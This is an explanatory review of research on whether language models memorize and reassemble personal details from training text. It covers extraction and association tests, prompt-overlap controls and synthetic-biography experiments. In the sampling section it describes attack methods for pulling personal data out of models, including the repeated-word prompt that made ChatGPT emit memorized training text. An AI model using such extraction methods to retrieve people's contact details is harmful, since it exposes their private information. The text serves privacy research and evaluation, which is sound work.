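# Whether language models reassemble personal profiles from scattered training text

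## What it would mean for a model to build a profile

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models. Developers train them on a very large collection of web pages, forum posts, books and other documents, called the training text. Much of it is about people, and often someone else wrote it. *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (Brown, Lee and colleagues, 2022) gives the hypothetical example of a woman called Alice, whose messages are deleted from a data set. Her private news remains in the data because her friend Bob repeated it in a message of his own.

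In everyday use, a profile is a set of facts about one person that somebody has gathered from different places. EU data protection law uses a related but narrower term, profiling, for automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person. Whether training a language model produces profiles is disputed. Nothing in training text marks which passages concern the same person, so on one view the text contains no profiles, and a developer that never connects the passages builds none. OpenAI states in its article *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* that it uses training data to develop abilities such as reasoning, "not to build profiles of individuals". In 2025 a Cologne court let Meta train on Facebook and Instagram posts, partly because Meta did not deliberately link the data of any one user, according to a summary of the ruling by the law firm Freshfields (2025).

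The opposing view is that a model may connect facts about a person while learning to predict text, even if the developer does not. Germany's federal data protection commissioner, BfDI (2025), warned that models can reproduce personal information from their training text and that their output can therefore allow conclusions about specific individuals. The commissioner did not claim that models join facts from separate sources, which they would have to do to build a profile.

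### How next-word training works

Text enters a model as tokens, chunks that are often smaller than a word. *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), by Hamburg's data protection authority, HmbBfDI, uses the invented name Mia Müller, which a common tokenizer splits into "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". A model has a fixed set of tokens, usually several tens of thousands. Given any text, it computes the probability that each of these tokens comes next.

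OpenAI illustrates training with the sentence "Instead of turning left, she turned ___". Early on, the model's completions are close to random. After each attempt, the training program slightly changes the model's internal numbers to raise the probability it gives to the token that actually followed. The usual measure of error is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, which is about 4.6 for a probability of 0.01 and 0.7 for a probability of 0.5. The program repeats this step across the whole pool of text. No part of the procedure refers to people, so the model learns to predict a surname in the same way it learns to predict the word "right".

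The internal numbers are the model's parameters, or weights, which determine how strongly each unit in a neural network passes its signal to the next layer. Llama 3, a family of models from Meta, has versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, and the same parameters are used for recipes, court reports and club newsletters. A model therefore holds no table of people like the one in a customer database, where a clerk can search for a name and read, correct or delete the row. KC, Neekhra and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Disclosure* that a model need not keep a personal detail as a separate record with its own address, which makes it hard to give people access to their data or to erase it.

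HmbBfDI concluded from the missing table that language models store no personal data. It argued that "ller" often follows "Mü" because of a pattern in the German language, which tells us nothing about a woman called Mia Müller. The argument is right for that pair of tokens but much weaker for longer stretches of text, because a model computes its probabilities from all the preceding text. A full name followed by "lives in" may occur for only one person in the entire training pool. If training has raised the probability of one particular town after exactly those words, the parameters serve the same function as a database entry whenever somebody types them.

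The EDPB (2024), the joint body of the EU's data protection regulators, took roughly this position five months after the Hamburg paper. It agreed that models usually contain no records that anyone could isolate or link directly, but held that personal data may remain "absorbed" in the parameters and that people may still be able to obtain them. The Hamburg commissioner apparently came to agree. In *AI hot mess*, the law scholar Pesch (2025), who spoke to two people present at the Cologne hearing, reports that the commissioner abandoned the 2024 view there.

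### One woman in four documents

An invented case helps to keep apart several things that a model might do with such material. Suppose that a pool of training text contains these four documents, among billions of others:

- a rowing club's newsletter, which lists "Oda Krellin, Tarnwick" as winner of a race;
- a company page, which introduces Oda Krellin as payroll manager of Pellmore Pumps;
- a forum post in which a user called greywren61 describes living with lupus;
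- another post by greywren61, who complains that the slipway in Tarnwick has iced over.

Oda Krellin wrote both forum posts. No document contains that fact, and no label in the pool connects any of the four.

Suppose someone types the lines of the newsletter that lead up to the race result, and the model continues with "Oda Krellin, Tarnwick". Researchers call it memorization when a model repeats a passage it could not have guessed, and they call getting the passage out extraction. The person typing must already have the surrounding text, and the model only has to have learned a long string of tokens in the right order.

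Association requires more than memorization. For example, the user types "Oda Krellin lives in", a phrase that occurs nowhere in the newsletter, and the model supplies the town. Shao, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Association Capabilities of Large Language Models*, illustrate the difference with an email that closes "Have a great day", followed by a name and an address. A model has memorized the address if it completes it after the exact closing words, and has associated it with its owner if it completes it after "The email address of John Doe is". In their definition of association, the prompt contains only one of the two details, and whoever writes it has no access to the training text. They concede that association may rest on some memorization. Association is still the greater risk, since a stranger with only a name can use it. But both details still come from a single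 document, where they appeared side by side.

Cross-document linking means connecting details that never appeared together in one document. The town is in the newsletter and the job is on the company page, so a model that can say where the payroll manager of Pellmore Pumps lives has connected the two through the name. The forum posts share a nickname, so a model might connect lupus with Tarnwick without knowing who greywren61 is. *Profiling for Pennies* (2026), a study of AI agents that search the web for personal information, lists people's habit of using one nickname on several platforms among the reasons why fragments are easy to match. A shared name can also mislead a model. If two women are called Oda Krellin, a model that links details by name will merge them and give one of them the other's job.

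No document says that Oda Krellin has lupus, and the four together do not prove it, since only a town links her name to the nickname. Suppose that the complaint about the slipway marks greywren61 as one of 40 rowers in Tarnwick. A perfect reasoner with no other clues would then give Oda about a 1 in 40 chance of being the author. If lupus affects one adult in a thousand, her estimated chance of having it is still about 25 times the base rate, which is the chance that general statistics alone would give. Working out an unstated fact from clues that correlate with it is called attribute inference. When the clues come from training text and none of them is in the prompt, researchers call it out-of-context reasoning. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), for instance, models that had seen only the outcomes of single coin flips in training could state whether the coin was biased.

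Such inference can harm people whether it succeeds or fails. KC and colleagues note that an inference that indirectly reveals someone's health may fall under the stricter legal rules for sensitive data even if the model has repeated no record. In the Tarnwick case, a model that named any one of the 40 rowers would attach an illness to the wrong person about 39 times out of 40. Pesch thinks false statements about people in the training text should worry us more than leaks.

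### The developer, the model and the user

Arguments about profiles often conflate three separate questions: whether the developer links records on purpose, whether the trained model holds linked facts, and whether a user can extract them.

Documents and testimony can establish what a developer does on purpose. OpenAI's statement about not building profiles and the Cologne court's point about targeted linking both concern deliberate conduct, and both may be accurate. They would still be accurate if training had linked Oda Krellin's job to her town as a side effect, because next-word prediction reinforces any pattern that lowers the error, whatever the developer intended. That doesn't mean training has made this link, and one mention in a newsletter and one on a company page are very little data to learn it from.

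It is harder to establish what information the model holds, because nobody can read it directly from the parameters. Researchers mostly question the model and draw inferences from its answers. A correct answer that guessing can't explain shows that the information was there, but a wrong answer is much weaker evidence that it was missing. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained models on invented chat logs under randomly assigned usernames, with each log written to fit a persona, or short character description. Given a username and ten personas, the models did about as well as chance at choosing the right persona. Given a persona and ten usernames, the best model chose the right username 34% of the time for chats that appeared 64 times in training. Anyone who had asked only the first kind of question would have concluded that the models had not connected usernames with personas.

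Access depends on the product as well as the model. OpenAI trains its models to avoid answering requests for private information about individuals. Such a refusal protects Oda Krellin from a casual user, but it is not evidence about what the model's parameters contain. The same caution applies to methods that make a model appear to forget. *Sleeping Secrets* (2026), a study of how further training can bring private details back, calls information "hidden" when direct questions rarely recover it, and stresses that this implies neither that the information is gone nor that it is intact.

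A chatbot can also seem to have built a profile from its training text when it did not. Many chatbots search the web or draw on notes from earlier conversations. If such a chatbot reports where the payroll manager of Pellmore Pumps lives, it may have found the newsletter and the company page a moment before. The user then has a small profile, but the model's parameters may have contributed only the ability to read those sources. To find out what the model learned in training, researchers have to test it with search and memory switched off.

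### Training with and without the documents

Even with search off, a model can answer a question about a person correctly in several ways. It may have linked two documents, learned both facts from a third, such as a local news item, or guessed. Guesses account for more correct answers than one might expect. *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (2026) reports tests in which models produced few correct personal details by association, mostly by following cues in the prompt. Roughly half of those details were general email domains such as Hotmail, which a model can guess for anyone.

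A cleaner method is to train the model again without the text in question. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) defines the memorization of a training example $x$ as a difference between two averages:

$$\text{mem}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{S \ni x}[M(A(S), x)] - \mathbb{E}_{S' \not\ni x}[M(A(S'), x)]$$

Here $A(S)$ is the model trained on a set of documents $S$, and $M$ measures how well that model does on $x$. The first average runs over models that had $x$ in their training text, and the second over models that did not. If both groups do well, the example was easy to predict and the score is near zero. A large score means that models do much better on the example when they have seen it in training.

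Linking involves two documents, so the comparison needs four kinds of training text: one with both documents, one with each of them alone, and one with neither. The question must need both. "In which town does the payroll manager of Pellmore Pumps live?" qualifies, because it leaves out the name that joins the company page to the newsletter. One invented woman would prove little, so a researcher would write such pairs of documents for thousands of invented people and average over them. Suppose the results came out as follows (the figures are made up):

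| Training text contains | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Company page and newsletter | 60% |
| Company page only | 10% |
| Newsletter only | 5% |
| Neither | 1% |

With the company page alone a model does better than with neither, perhaps because it guesses a town near the firm. With the newsletter alone it gains a little from having seen the name Tarnwick at all. The company page by itself adds 9 points to the starting 1% and the newsletter adds 4, so without any linking one would expect about 14% from the two together. The remaining 46 points are the evidence for linking. In symbols, with $a$ for the share of correct answers:

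$$a_{\text{both}} - a_{\text{page}} - a_{\text{newsletter}} + a_{\text{neither}} = 0.60 - 0.10 - 0.05 + 0.01 = 0.46$$

Simply comparing "both" with "neither" would have given 59 points and credited linking with what each document does alone.

It also matters whether the model may write out intermediate steps before it answers. *Understanding the Role of Reasoning Data in Pretraining* (2026) uses an invented world of 32 people and 32 relations, 1,024 facts in all, with each document stating one fact. One document might name a person's assessor and another that assessor's trainer, and the question asks for the trainer of the person's assessor. The worked answers in the training data write out each step, so a model that imitates them can recall one fact, write it down and go on to the next. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) describes a stricter test with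 100,000 invented people. A typical question asks for the birthday of someone's friend's enemy, and the model has to answer at once, without writing down who the friend is. Success on this test suggests that the model can connect the facts internally, while success with written steps shows that it can recall facts one at a time and join them as it writes, which is enough for a user who wants to know where a particular person lives.

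Wei and colleagues came closest to this comparison at a realistic size. They trained pairs of models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 or 500 billion tokens of web text. One model in each pair was trained on the plain text, and the other on the same text with planted passages, including invented biographies with nine details each. They randomly chose whether to leave each passage out or include it up to 256 times, so the omitted passages served as a comparison group within the same model. They also removed 7,540 web documents that matched the planted material, which guards against the stray third document. For biographies that appeared 16 times, the larger model trained on 100 billion tokens filled in missing details with close to 100% accuracy when the prompt gave most of the rest of the biography. Accuracy fell considerably when the prompt gave only the name. These are strong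 results on memorization and association, but they don't show whether models link scattered details, because each biography contained all nine details about a person.

Few groups can afford even this much. The largest training set in *Hubble* is about a thirtieth of the 15 trillion tokens used to train Llama 3, and outsiders cannot retrain a company's model with two chosen documents removed. Someone who questions a finished commercial model therefore sees the result for only one row of the table, usually without knowing which row.

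## Probing trained models for personal details

Researchers test whether a trained model holds someone's personal details in two standard ways. In an extraction test, they give the model the text that came before a detail in the training data, or let it write freely, and check the output for copied training text. In an association test, they give the model a person's name and ask for the detail. Only the association test starts with a chosen person, as someone building a profile would.

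Suppose the company page introducing Oda Krellin also lists her direct line, 01632 960417. To test for extraction, a researcher gives the model the 50 to 200 tokens that come just before the number and lets it continue. The extraction succeeds if the continuation contains the exact number. The researcher can have the model choose the most probable token every time, which gives a single fixed continuation, or sample a few dozen random continuations and check whether any of them contains the number.

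This procedure requires the training text. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, call the memorization it finds "discoverable" and reserve "extractable" for what an outsider can get out without that text. The outsider usually has to sample the model by starting it with nothing or a few words, collecting a large amount of output, and working out afterwards which parts are copies.

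Neither prompting a model with the text that precedes a personal detail nor sampling from it freely is much use for looking somebody up. Someone who has the text of a company page up to the phone number can usually read the number too, so the model adds nothing. *Are Large Pre-Trained Language Models Leaking Your Personal Information?* (Huang, Shao and Chang, 2022) makes this point about public text. If the page is private, an outsider doesn't have the passage to prompt with. Free sampling needs no passage, but the outsider can't choose whose details appear. The output may still contain a name, an address and a phone number together, like a database record, but in that case whoever wrote the original page compiled the record and the model copied it.

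In an association test, the researcher gives the model only a prompt such as "The phone number of Oda Krellin is" and compares the completion with the true number.

### Sampling GPT-2 and ChatGPT

In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) extended free sampling from small laboratory models to GPT-2, which OpenAI had trained on 40 gigabytes of web text. They used the largest version, which has 1.5 billion parameters. They generated 200,000 samples of 256 tokens in each of three ways: with no prompt, with no prompt but extra randomness in the first 20 tokens, and with a prompt of 5 to 10 tokens of web text. They then had to find copied training text among the 600,000 samples.

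One clue is how easily the model predicts its own output. The usual measure is perplexity, which for a text of $n$ tokens is

$$P = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log f(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right)$$

where $f$ is the probability that the model gives to each token after all the previous ones. If every token has a probability of 0.5, the perplexity is 2; if every token has a probability of 0.01, it is 100. Low perplexity turned out to be a poor guide by itself, because GPT-2 also assigns high probability to the numbers from 1 to 100 or to one sentence repeated over and over. So Carlini and colleagues also ranked the samples by comparing perplexity with other measures, for example with how far zlib, an ordinary compression program, could shrink the text. Repetitive text shrinks well. A passage that the model predicts easily and zlib can hardly shrink is likely to be a copy.

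The researchers combined three ways of sampling with six ways of ranking and took 100 top-ranked samples from each of the 18 combinations. They searched the web for these 1,800 samples by hand, and OpenAI checked them against the original training text. Of the 1,800, 604 were copies of training text. Among the copies, 46 contained the names of individuals, not counting news stories, and 32 contained contact details, half for businesses and half for private individuals. One output gave a person's full name, postal address, email address, phone number and fax number. Another gave the usernames of six people in an online chat that appeared in only one training document.

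The total is only about 0.1% of the 600,000 samples, but Carlini and colleagues regard it as a very loose lower bound because they inspected only 1,800. They also found that extraction depended heavily on the prompt. Of the 273 copies they first extracted using short web openings as prompts, GPT-2 reproduced none reliably when given the same opening again, but nearly all when given the whole text up to the copied passage.

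Nasr and colleagues tested ChatGPT, which then ran on gpt-3.5-turbo. In ordinary use it reproduced almost no training text. When they asked it to repeat one word, such as "poem", forever, it often stopped after a number of repetitions and produced unrelated text, some of it copied from training data. They compared the output with nine terabytes of public web text and counted a passage as copied only if at least 50 tokens in a row matched. They chose this threshold by checking news articles written after the web text was collected, where no accidental overlap was longer than 25 tokens. They recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages for $200 in fees.

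Nasr and colleagues used search patterns and a language model to look for phone numbers, email and postal addresses, social media handles, web addresses, and names with birthdays in 15,000 outputs. They then looked up each detail in the public text and confirmed memorized details in 16.9% of the outputs. The number of people is much smaller than this share might suggest, as Nasr and colleagues speak of dozens of individuals.

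In a follow-up test, the researchers took the 1,000 longest passages they knew the model had memorized and prompted it with all but the last 50 tokens of each. The chat model supplied the missing tokens exactly in 3.5% of cases, while gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a related model without the conversational training, did so in 75%. An auditor who tested only the chatbot with ordinary prefixes would have missed more than nine in ten of the passages. The repeated-word attack worked on no other commercial model they tried, and they reported it to OpenAI 90 days before publishing.

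### How often a given document leaks

*Leak It* (Maricato, 2026) measures how likely a model is to reproduce the email address or phone number in a particular document, which counts from free sampling don't show. Maricato used Pythia, a family of open models trained on the Pile, a public collection of about 800 gigabytes of text, so anyone can check what the models saw. He took 500 documents from the Pile, 300 with an email address and 200 with a phone number. He gave the model the text immediately before each identifier, drew 32 random continuations, and recorded a hit if any of them contained the identifier exactly.

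A hit of this kind might mean little, because some addresses, such as a large company's support address, appear so often that a model produces them in many contexts. Maricato therefore repeated each query with a mismatched prefix from an unrelated context and discarded the hit if the identifier appeared there too. On the Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters, 83 of the 500 documents (16.6%) passed both steps, comprising 64 of the 300 email addresses and 19 of the 200 phone numbers. Without this control, the figure for email addresses would have been 26.7% instead of 21.3%.

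Documents leaked more often when the preceding text was code, markup or a configuration file (36%) than when it was ordinary prose (12%). The overall share that leaked rose from 5.6% in a model with 410 million parameters to 16.6% in one with 6.9 billion, while the share that failed the control stayed at about 6%. Removing duplicate documents from the training text, a common recommendation, did not detectably reduce leakage, although the test was too small to detect a modest effect. At 2.8 billion parameters, 14.0% of the documents leaked from the model trained on the deduplicated Pile and 12.8% from the model trained on the ordinary Pile.

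Extraction also depends on the exact wording of the document. In *Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII*, Nazare, Profico and colleagues (2026) prompted seven models with 200 tokens that preceded an email address, a phone number or a Twitter handle on a web page in the Pile. GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, completed 726 of 4,695 email addresses. When the researchers reworded the English prompts but kept the topic and general meaning, the models recovered only a quarter to a third as many email addresses and Twitter handles. Faithful translation reduced recovery less in multilingual models. Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters still recovered 59% as many email addresses with prompts translated into French, whereas GPT-J, trained mostly on English, recovered 17% as many.

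These experiments leave little doubt that models retain some personal details from individual documents. But someone who knows only roughly what a page says about Oda Krellin would extract much less from the models than someone who has the page open.

### Asking by name

Huang and colleagues ran both tests on the same people. They used the Enron emails, which are part of the Pile and contain over 600,000 messages by employees of the American energy company. They excluded addresses at Enron itself because these followed an obvious pattern of first name, dot, surname, which left 3,238 pairs of a name and an outside address. They tested GPT-Neo, an open model family trained on the Pile, at 125 million, 1.3 billion and 2.7 billion parameters.

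When Huang and colleagues prompted the largest model with the 200 tokens preceding each address, it recovered 8.80% of the addresses. When the prompt was "the email address of [name] is", it got one right out of 3,238. The most successful prompt without the original context imitated the header of a forwarded message, stopping where the address would normally appear, and produced 40 correct addresses (1.24%). Of those, 36 followed a common pattern, such as an initial and a surname. A shorter version of the header, without the line announcing an original message, produced none. Huang and colleagues took this as a sign that the model was mainly continuing a familiar string and had not connected the address with its owner.

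The researchers made two comparisons that later work has often lacked. They first tested the header prompt on email addresses that did not occur in the training text. It recovered 0.19% of them, compared with 1.24% of the addresses that did occur, so something learned in training did help. They also compared the model with a simple rule that guessed addresses from names. Given five examples of names and addresses from the same domain, the largest model completed 37% of the addresses correctly. The rule, which applied the most common pattern in those examples, got 47%, so the model gave no advantage here to an attacker who knows where someone works.

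Shao and colleagues extended the experiment to larger models and to phone numbers. They tested 3,294 names with email addresses on models of up to 20 billion parameters, all trained on the Pile. The table shows how many answers were correct for the plain question and for the header prompt, and how many header answers repeated a string from the training text word for word.

| Parameters | Plain question | Header prompt | Header answers that repeat a training string |
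|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 0 | 7 | 1 |
| 1.3 billion | 0 | 16 | 2 |
| 2.7 billion | 1 | 40 | 15 |
| 6 billion | 5 | 68 | 20 |
| 20 billion | 1 | 109 | 40 |

With the header prompt, accuracy rose from 0.21% to 3.31% as the models grew. With the plain question, the largest model answered one of 3,294 correctly. Phone numbers were harder. The best result was 25 correct out of 3,101 (0.81%), from the 20-billion-parameter model with the prompt "call [name] at".

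Shao and colleagues read the header results more pessimistically than Huang and colleagues had. Because 69 of the 109 correct answers did not repeat a training string, they saw this as evidence of association and warned that the risk would grow with model size. But the model could also have guessed those answers from the names. Shao and colleagues did not test addresses missing from the training text, so their experiment can't distinguish association from guessing.

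In 2023 Kim and colleagues proposed ProPILE, a set of methods for probing how readily a model links a name to personal details. *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* recounts their finding that carefully written prompts and soft prompt tuning both increased disclosure significantly. Soft prompt tuning replaces the words of a prompt with numbers, which a training program adjusts until the model outputs more of the details that the tester already knows. It requires access to the inside of the model, so it suits a developer checking its own product better than an outsider who can only use the chat window.

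Later prompts of this kind supply more than a name. A "twin" prompt contains a name and asks for one detail, as in "name: Oda Krellin, email:". A "triplet" prompt adds a known detail, such as her phone number, before asking for the address. Triplets are closer to profiling, in which someone uses the part of a profile they already have to obtain the rest. Whether triplets test for linking depends on where the name, number and address appeared in the training text.

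### Details that stood side by side

In the Enron emails, names and addresses came from the same place. A typical header gives the sender's name and, a few characters later, the sender's address. Shao and colleagues note that an address in this collection consistently appears alongside its owner's name. They built their explanation of association on this fact. For each pair they counted how often the two items stood near each other in the training text, and weighted each occurrence by distance. An occurrence within 10 characters counts 1, one at 10 to 20 characters counts 0.5, and the weights fall through 0.25 and 0.125 to 0.05 for distances of 100 to 200 characters. A name and an address that stand 15 characters apart in four emails and 80 characters apart in two would score

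$$4 \times 0.5 + 2 \times 0.125 = 2.25$$

The models answered correctly more often as the score rose, though each equal step in accuracy required multiplying the number of joint appearances. At similar scores, they did far better on general facts from Wikipedia, such as which country a town is in, than on email addresses. For pairs scoring around 10, the 6-billion-parameter model got more than 30% of the general facts right and under 5% of the addresses.

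Oda Krellin's employer and her town would score zero on this scale, since no document contains both. The measure is based on the assumption that association comes from being near each other in one text, and the data included no other kind of case. Shao and colleagues advise people not to post their name and phone number side by side if they want to keep models from associating them. This is sensible, but it would protect people less if a model could connect a name on one page with a number on another through some third detail, and their experiment could not have detected that.

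The triplets in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* have the same limitation. To build them, the researchers found web documents containing both an email address and a phone number, then searched for a person's name in the text between the two and 100 characters on either side. They kept a triplet if there was only one name, or if one name clearly belonged to the address. This is a sound way to get reliable data, but it guarantees that all three items appeared within a few lines of each other.

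Some of the sampling experiments produced text that joined separate documents and made false claims about real people. In one sample, GPT-2 wrote a news article about the real murder of a woman in 2013 and attributed the crime to one of the victims of a 2016 nightclub shooting in Orlando. Another sample began with the memorized biography of a pornography producer, then falsely described an American fashion model as a pornography actress. Carlini and colleagues confirm that the combined facts never appear in the same training documents. Nasr and colleagues saw ChatGPT similarly run together the memorized wording of two software licences. A model can evidently move from one document to another in mid-sentence. In these GPT-2 samples, the model combined passages because they were similar in kind, and it attached facts to the wrong people.

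### When the name gives the answer away

The most serious objection to the leak counts is that a prompt can contain most of the answer. Suppose a model was trained on no documents about Oda Krellin and is prompted with "The email of Oda Krellin is". Its training data included millions of addresses, many of them a first name, a dot and a surname at a common provider such as Gmail, so it completes the prompt with "oda.krellin" and the Gmail domain. If that happens to be her address, the test counts a leak, although anyone with a little experience of email could have guessed the address from her name.

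*Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* proposes a measure for this, called the overlap cue. It is the longest run of characters that the prompt shares with the correct answer, divided by the length of the answer:

$$c(s,p) = \frac{\mathrm{LCS}(s,p)}{|s|}$$

Here $s$ is the answer, $p$ is the prompt, and LCS is the length of their longest common substring after converting both to lowercase and removing spaces and punctuation. For an email address, the researchers calculate the cue separately for the part before the @ sign and for the domain without its ending, then average the two, weighted by length.

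In the example, "odakrellin" has 10 characters and all of them occur in the prompt, so its cue is 1. The domain "gmail" has 5 characters. The prompt contains the word "email", which shares "mail", so the cue is 4/5. The overall cue is therefore

$$\frac{10 \times 1 + 5 \times 0.8}{15} \approx 0.93$$

Now suppose her address is greywren61 at Gmail, after the nickname she uses on the forum. The prompt shares only the two letters "re" with the first part of the address, and the overall cue falls to 0.40, two thirds of which comes from the word "mail". If a model gave this address in answer to her name, guessing from the name would no longer explain it. The answer would also let the person asking identify her forum posts.

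The researchers applied the measure to almost 49,000 triplets in 32 languages. They used three models with 560 million, 1.3 billion and 13 billion parameters, which other groups had trained on a public collection of multilingual web text. Given a name, with or without the phone number, the largest model produced 172 correct email addresses in roughly 290,000 attempts, or 0.06%. Of these, 143 were Gmail addresses, in which the part before the @ sign overlapped with the prompt by 0.95 on average. For prompts with a cue below 0.36, the average in this test, the models recovered no address in any language. The models recovered phone numbers from a name even more rarely, in 12 cases with the largest model. In every case where the phone number was correct, the email address in the prompt already contained the digits.

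Two further findings are stronger evidence against memorization than these low rates. The researchers collected 16,826 comparable cases from outside the training text, removed any whose address also appeared in it, and ran the same tests. At every level of overlap, the models did about as well on these unseen addresses as on those they had been trained on. If the models were answering from memory, they should have done better on the trained addresses. The researchers also took the addresses that the largest model had produced from a name and prompted it with the 100 tokens that precede each address in the training text. It produced only three of them again. A model that had stored an address with its owner's name would normally be expected to complete it from the original passage too.

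Prefix tests were only slightly more successful. Given the preceding text, the largest model completed 527 email addresses (1.08%). The average cue was 0.90 for these addresses and 0.50 for the ones it missed. The model also completed 118 phone numbers, but many of these came from prompts that already contained a nearly identical number, such as a fax number that differed only in the last digit. Half of the phone numbers came from French pages, where such near-duplicates were especially common.

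To see whether the choice of data explained the difference from earlier work, the researchers returned to the Enron emails and GPT-J. Four prompts containing a name produced 28 correct addresses, a rate of 0.21%. The researchers conclude that earlier studies substantially overestimated the privacy risk, and that leakage is rare when the prompt does not reveal the answer.

### What the objection leaves standing

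The objection rules out most correct email addresses as evidence of association. It also applies to part of the result in *Leak It*, even though that test uses a mismatched prefix. For example, a page might read "For payroll questions at Pellmore Pumps, write to Oda Krellin at" and then give her work address, which consists of her name and the company's. A model that had never seen the page could work out the address from this sentence. It would not produce the address after an unrelated prefix that lacked her name and employer, so the test would count the document as a leak. Maricato argues that nobody can reproduce by chance the identifier of a document outside the training text, but the results on unseen addresses contradict this for addresses built from names. His 21.3% for email addresses is therefore best read as an upper estimate of what the model had memorized under those conditions.

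It is unclear how much of the leakage is guesswork. Prefix tests on email addresses have given results from about 1% to 21%, partly because Maricato allowed 32 attempts per address while the others took the single most probable continuation. Nazare and colleagues did not measure overlap, but their paraphrasing experiment suggests that most leaks depended on the particular passage. Rewording the prompt around the names eliminated two thirds to three quarters of the leaks, whereas it should have had little effect if the models had mainly been constructing addresses from names. The inference isn't conclusive, because rewording can also remove other hints, such as a phrase that announces an address.

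The evidence for extraction is stronger when the details can't be guessed. GPT-2 reproduced a random 32-digit identifier that occurred in one training document, without a prompt that could have contained part of it. The 19 phone numbers in *Leak It* are also hard to explain by the owners' names, although some of the preceding passages may have included a similar number. Extraction is therefore a real effect, but it happens less often for ordinary contact details than the headline figures imply.

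The remaining evidence for association is thin. It consists mainly of Huang and colleagues' finding that GPT-Neo correctly predicted 1.24% of email addresses in the training text and 0.19% of those outside it. The addresses it got right had appeared in the training text a median of about 20 times, compared with 6 for the whole set. So a small model could sometimes associate a name with an address that repeatedly appeared beside it, mostly when the prompt copied the layout of the emails.

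The cue-controlled test excludes answers a model could have guessed because they can't demonstrate memory, but the model may well have memorized some of them. The comparison with unseen addresses can detect this only on average, so a handful of memorized addresses could be hidden among thousands of guesses. The largest model had 13 billion parameters, small for a commercial system in 2026, and the researchers examined only the models' output, not their internals. Most of the people in the triplets were also obscure, and the test doesn't cover anyone whose details appear on hundreds of pages.

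None of these experiments asked a model to connect facts from separate documents, so they don't rule it out. But if a model of this size can rarely give an ordinary person's address even when the training text puts it a few characters from their name, it is unlikely to connect a single line in a rowing newsletter with a single line on a company website about the same person.

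## Training experiments with one person's facts in separate documents

Researchers control what a model has read about a person by inventing people and writing the documents about them. They then ask the trained model questions whose answers appear only in those documents. Most of these experiments use small models or briefly train an existing model further, which is called fine-tuning.

### How a name can join two documents

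Training never compares two documents. At some point the training program reaches the rowing club's newsletter and raises the probability that "Tarnwick" follows a text ending in "Oda Krellin". Much later it reaches the Pellmore Pumps page and raises the probability that "payroll manager" follows her name there. If $P$ is the probability that the model gives to the next words, the two documents contribute two terms to the total error that training reduces:

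$$-\ln P(\text{Tarnwick} \mid \ldots\text{Oda Krellin}) \; - \; \ln P(\text{payroll manager} \mid \ldots\text{Oda Krellin})$$

The terms share only the name and the parameters that process it. By the last token of "Krellin", the model's layers have turned the name into a long list of numbers that shapes what the model predicts next. Training on each document changes how the model computes or uses this list. After training, the model might use the list to predict the town after "lives in" and the job after "works as". The name would then let the model retrieve both facts, although no training step had included both documents.

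Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested whether models attach facts to names. They invented 100,000 people, each with a unique full name and six details: birth date, birthplace, university, degree subject, employer and the employer's city. They drew the first five at random, so a model could not guess one from another, while the employer determined the city. Each biography had six sentences, one per detail, with wording from about 50 templates for each detail. They trained models with 124 million parameters on these biographies alone, then fine-tuned them on questions and answers about half of the people. Finally, they asked the same questions about the other half, for whom correct answers had to come from the biographies.

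To find out where the models stored the details, Allen-Zhu and Li gave them each biography up to just before the first detail, when they had read little more than the person's name. They then trained a simple classifier to predict all six details from the model's internal activations at that point. When each person had five biographies that differed in wording and sentence order, the classifier was nearly 100% accurate for every detail, which showed that the models had tied the details to the name.

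One variation comes closer to separate documents. The standard biographies give the full name once and then use "she", "he" or "they". Allen-Zhu and Li instead repeated the full name in every sentence, so that each sentence made sense alone. With one biography per person, the classifier then recognized the start of the employer's name at that early point for about 53% of people, up from roughly 2%. With five differently worded biographies per person, the share rose from about 6% to 98%. This is good evidence that repeating a name helps a model link facts to it, but the sentences still stood next to each other in one short text. The experiment also could not show what happens when two people share a name, because the researchers had ruled out duplicates.

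Evidence from real text points weakly in the same direction. *LMEnt* (2025) compares training passages that name their subject with passages that use a pronoun or a description such as "the 47th president". Among facts that appeared more than 10 times, those the model got right had a slightly higher share of explicit names, and the gap was wider above 1,000 appearances. For facts that appeared 10 times or fewer, the passages always used explicit names, whether or not the model learned the fact. Facts about a payroll manager mentioned twice on the web would fall in this group, so naming her explicitly does not guarantee that a model learns anything about her.

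### Facts that a model stores but can't retrieve

When each invented person had only one biography, with the details always in the same order, the models learned the text almost perfectly, predicting the first token of each detail correctly more than 99% of the time. But after fine-tuning, they correctly answered only 9.7% of the questions about people outside the fine-tuning set. More than half of those correct answers were birth dates, which always came directly after the name. A larger model with 682 million parameters, which saw every biography 1,350 times, did no better.

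The classifier's results explain why. Its accuracy for the employer stayed at about 2% until the word before the employer's name, then jumped to almost 100%. The models had learned to predict the employer from the combination of birth date, birthplace, degree and other details in the biography. A question that contains only a name includes none of those details.

Varied text broke this dependence, as the results for the 124-million-parameter model show:

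| Training text about each person | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| One biography, fixed order | 9.7% |
| Five biographies, new wording, fixed order | 41% |
| Five biographies, same wording, new order | 70% |
| Five biographies, new wording and new order | 96.6% |

*How do language models learn facts?* (2025), a later study that reuses the biographies, cites earlier evidence that small models trained on them store and use knowledge much as large models do. The amount of repetition is probably a bigger difference between these experiments and commercial training than model size or the use of a single kind of text. Allen-Zhu and Li showed their models each biography hundreds of times, whereas a developer training on trillions of tokens usually uses each web page once or a few times.

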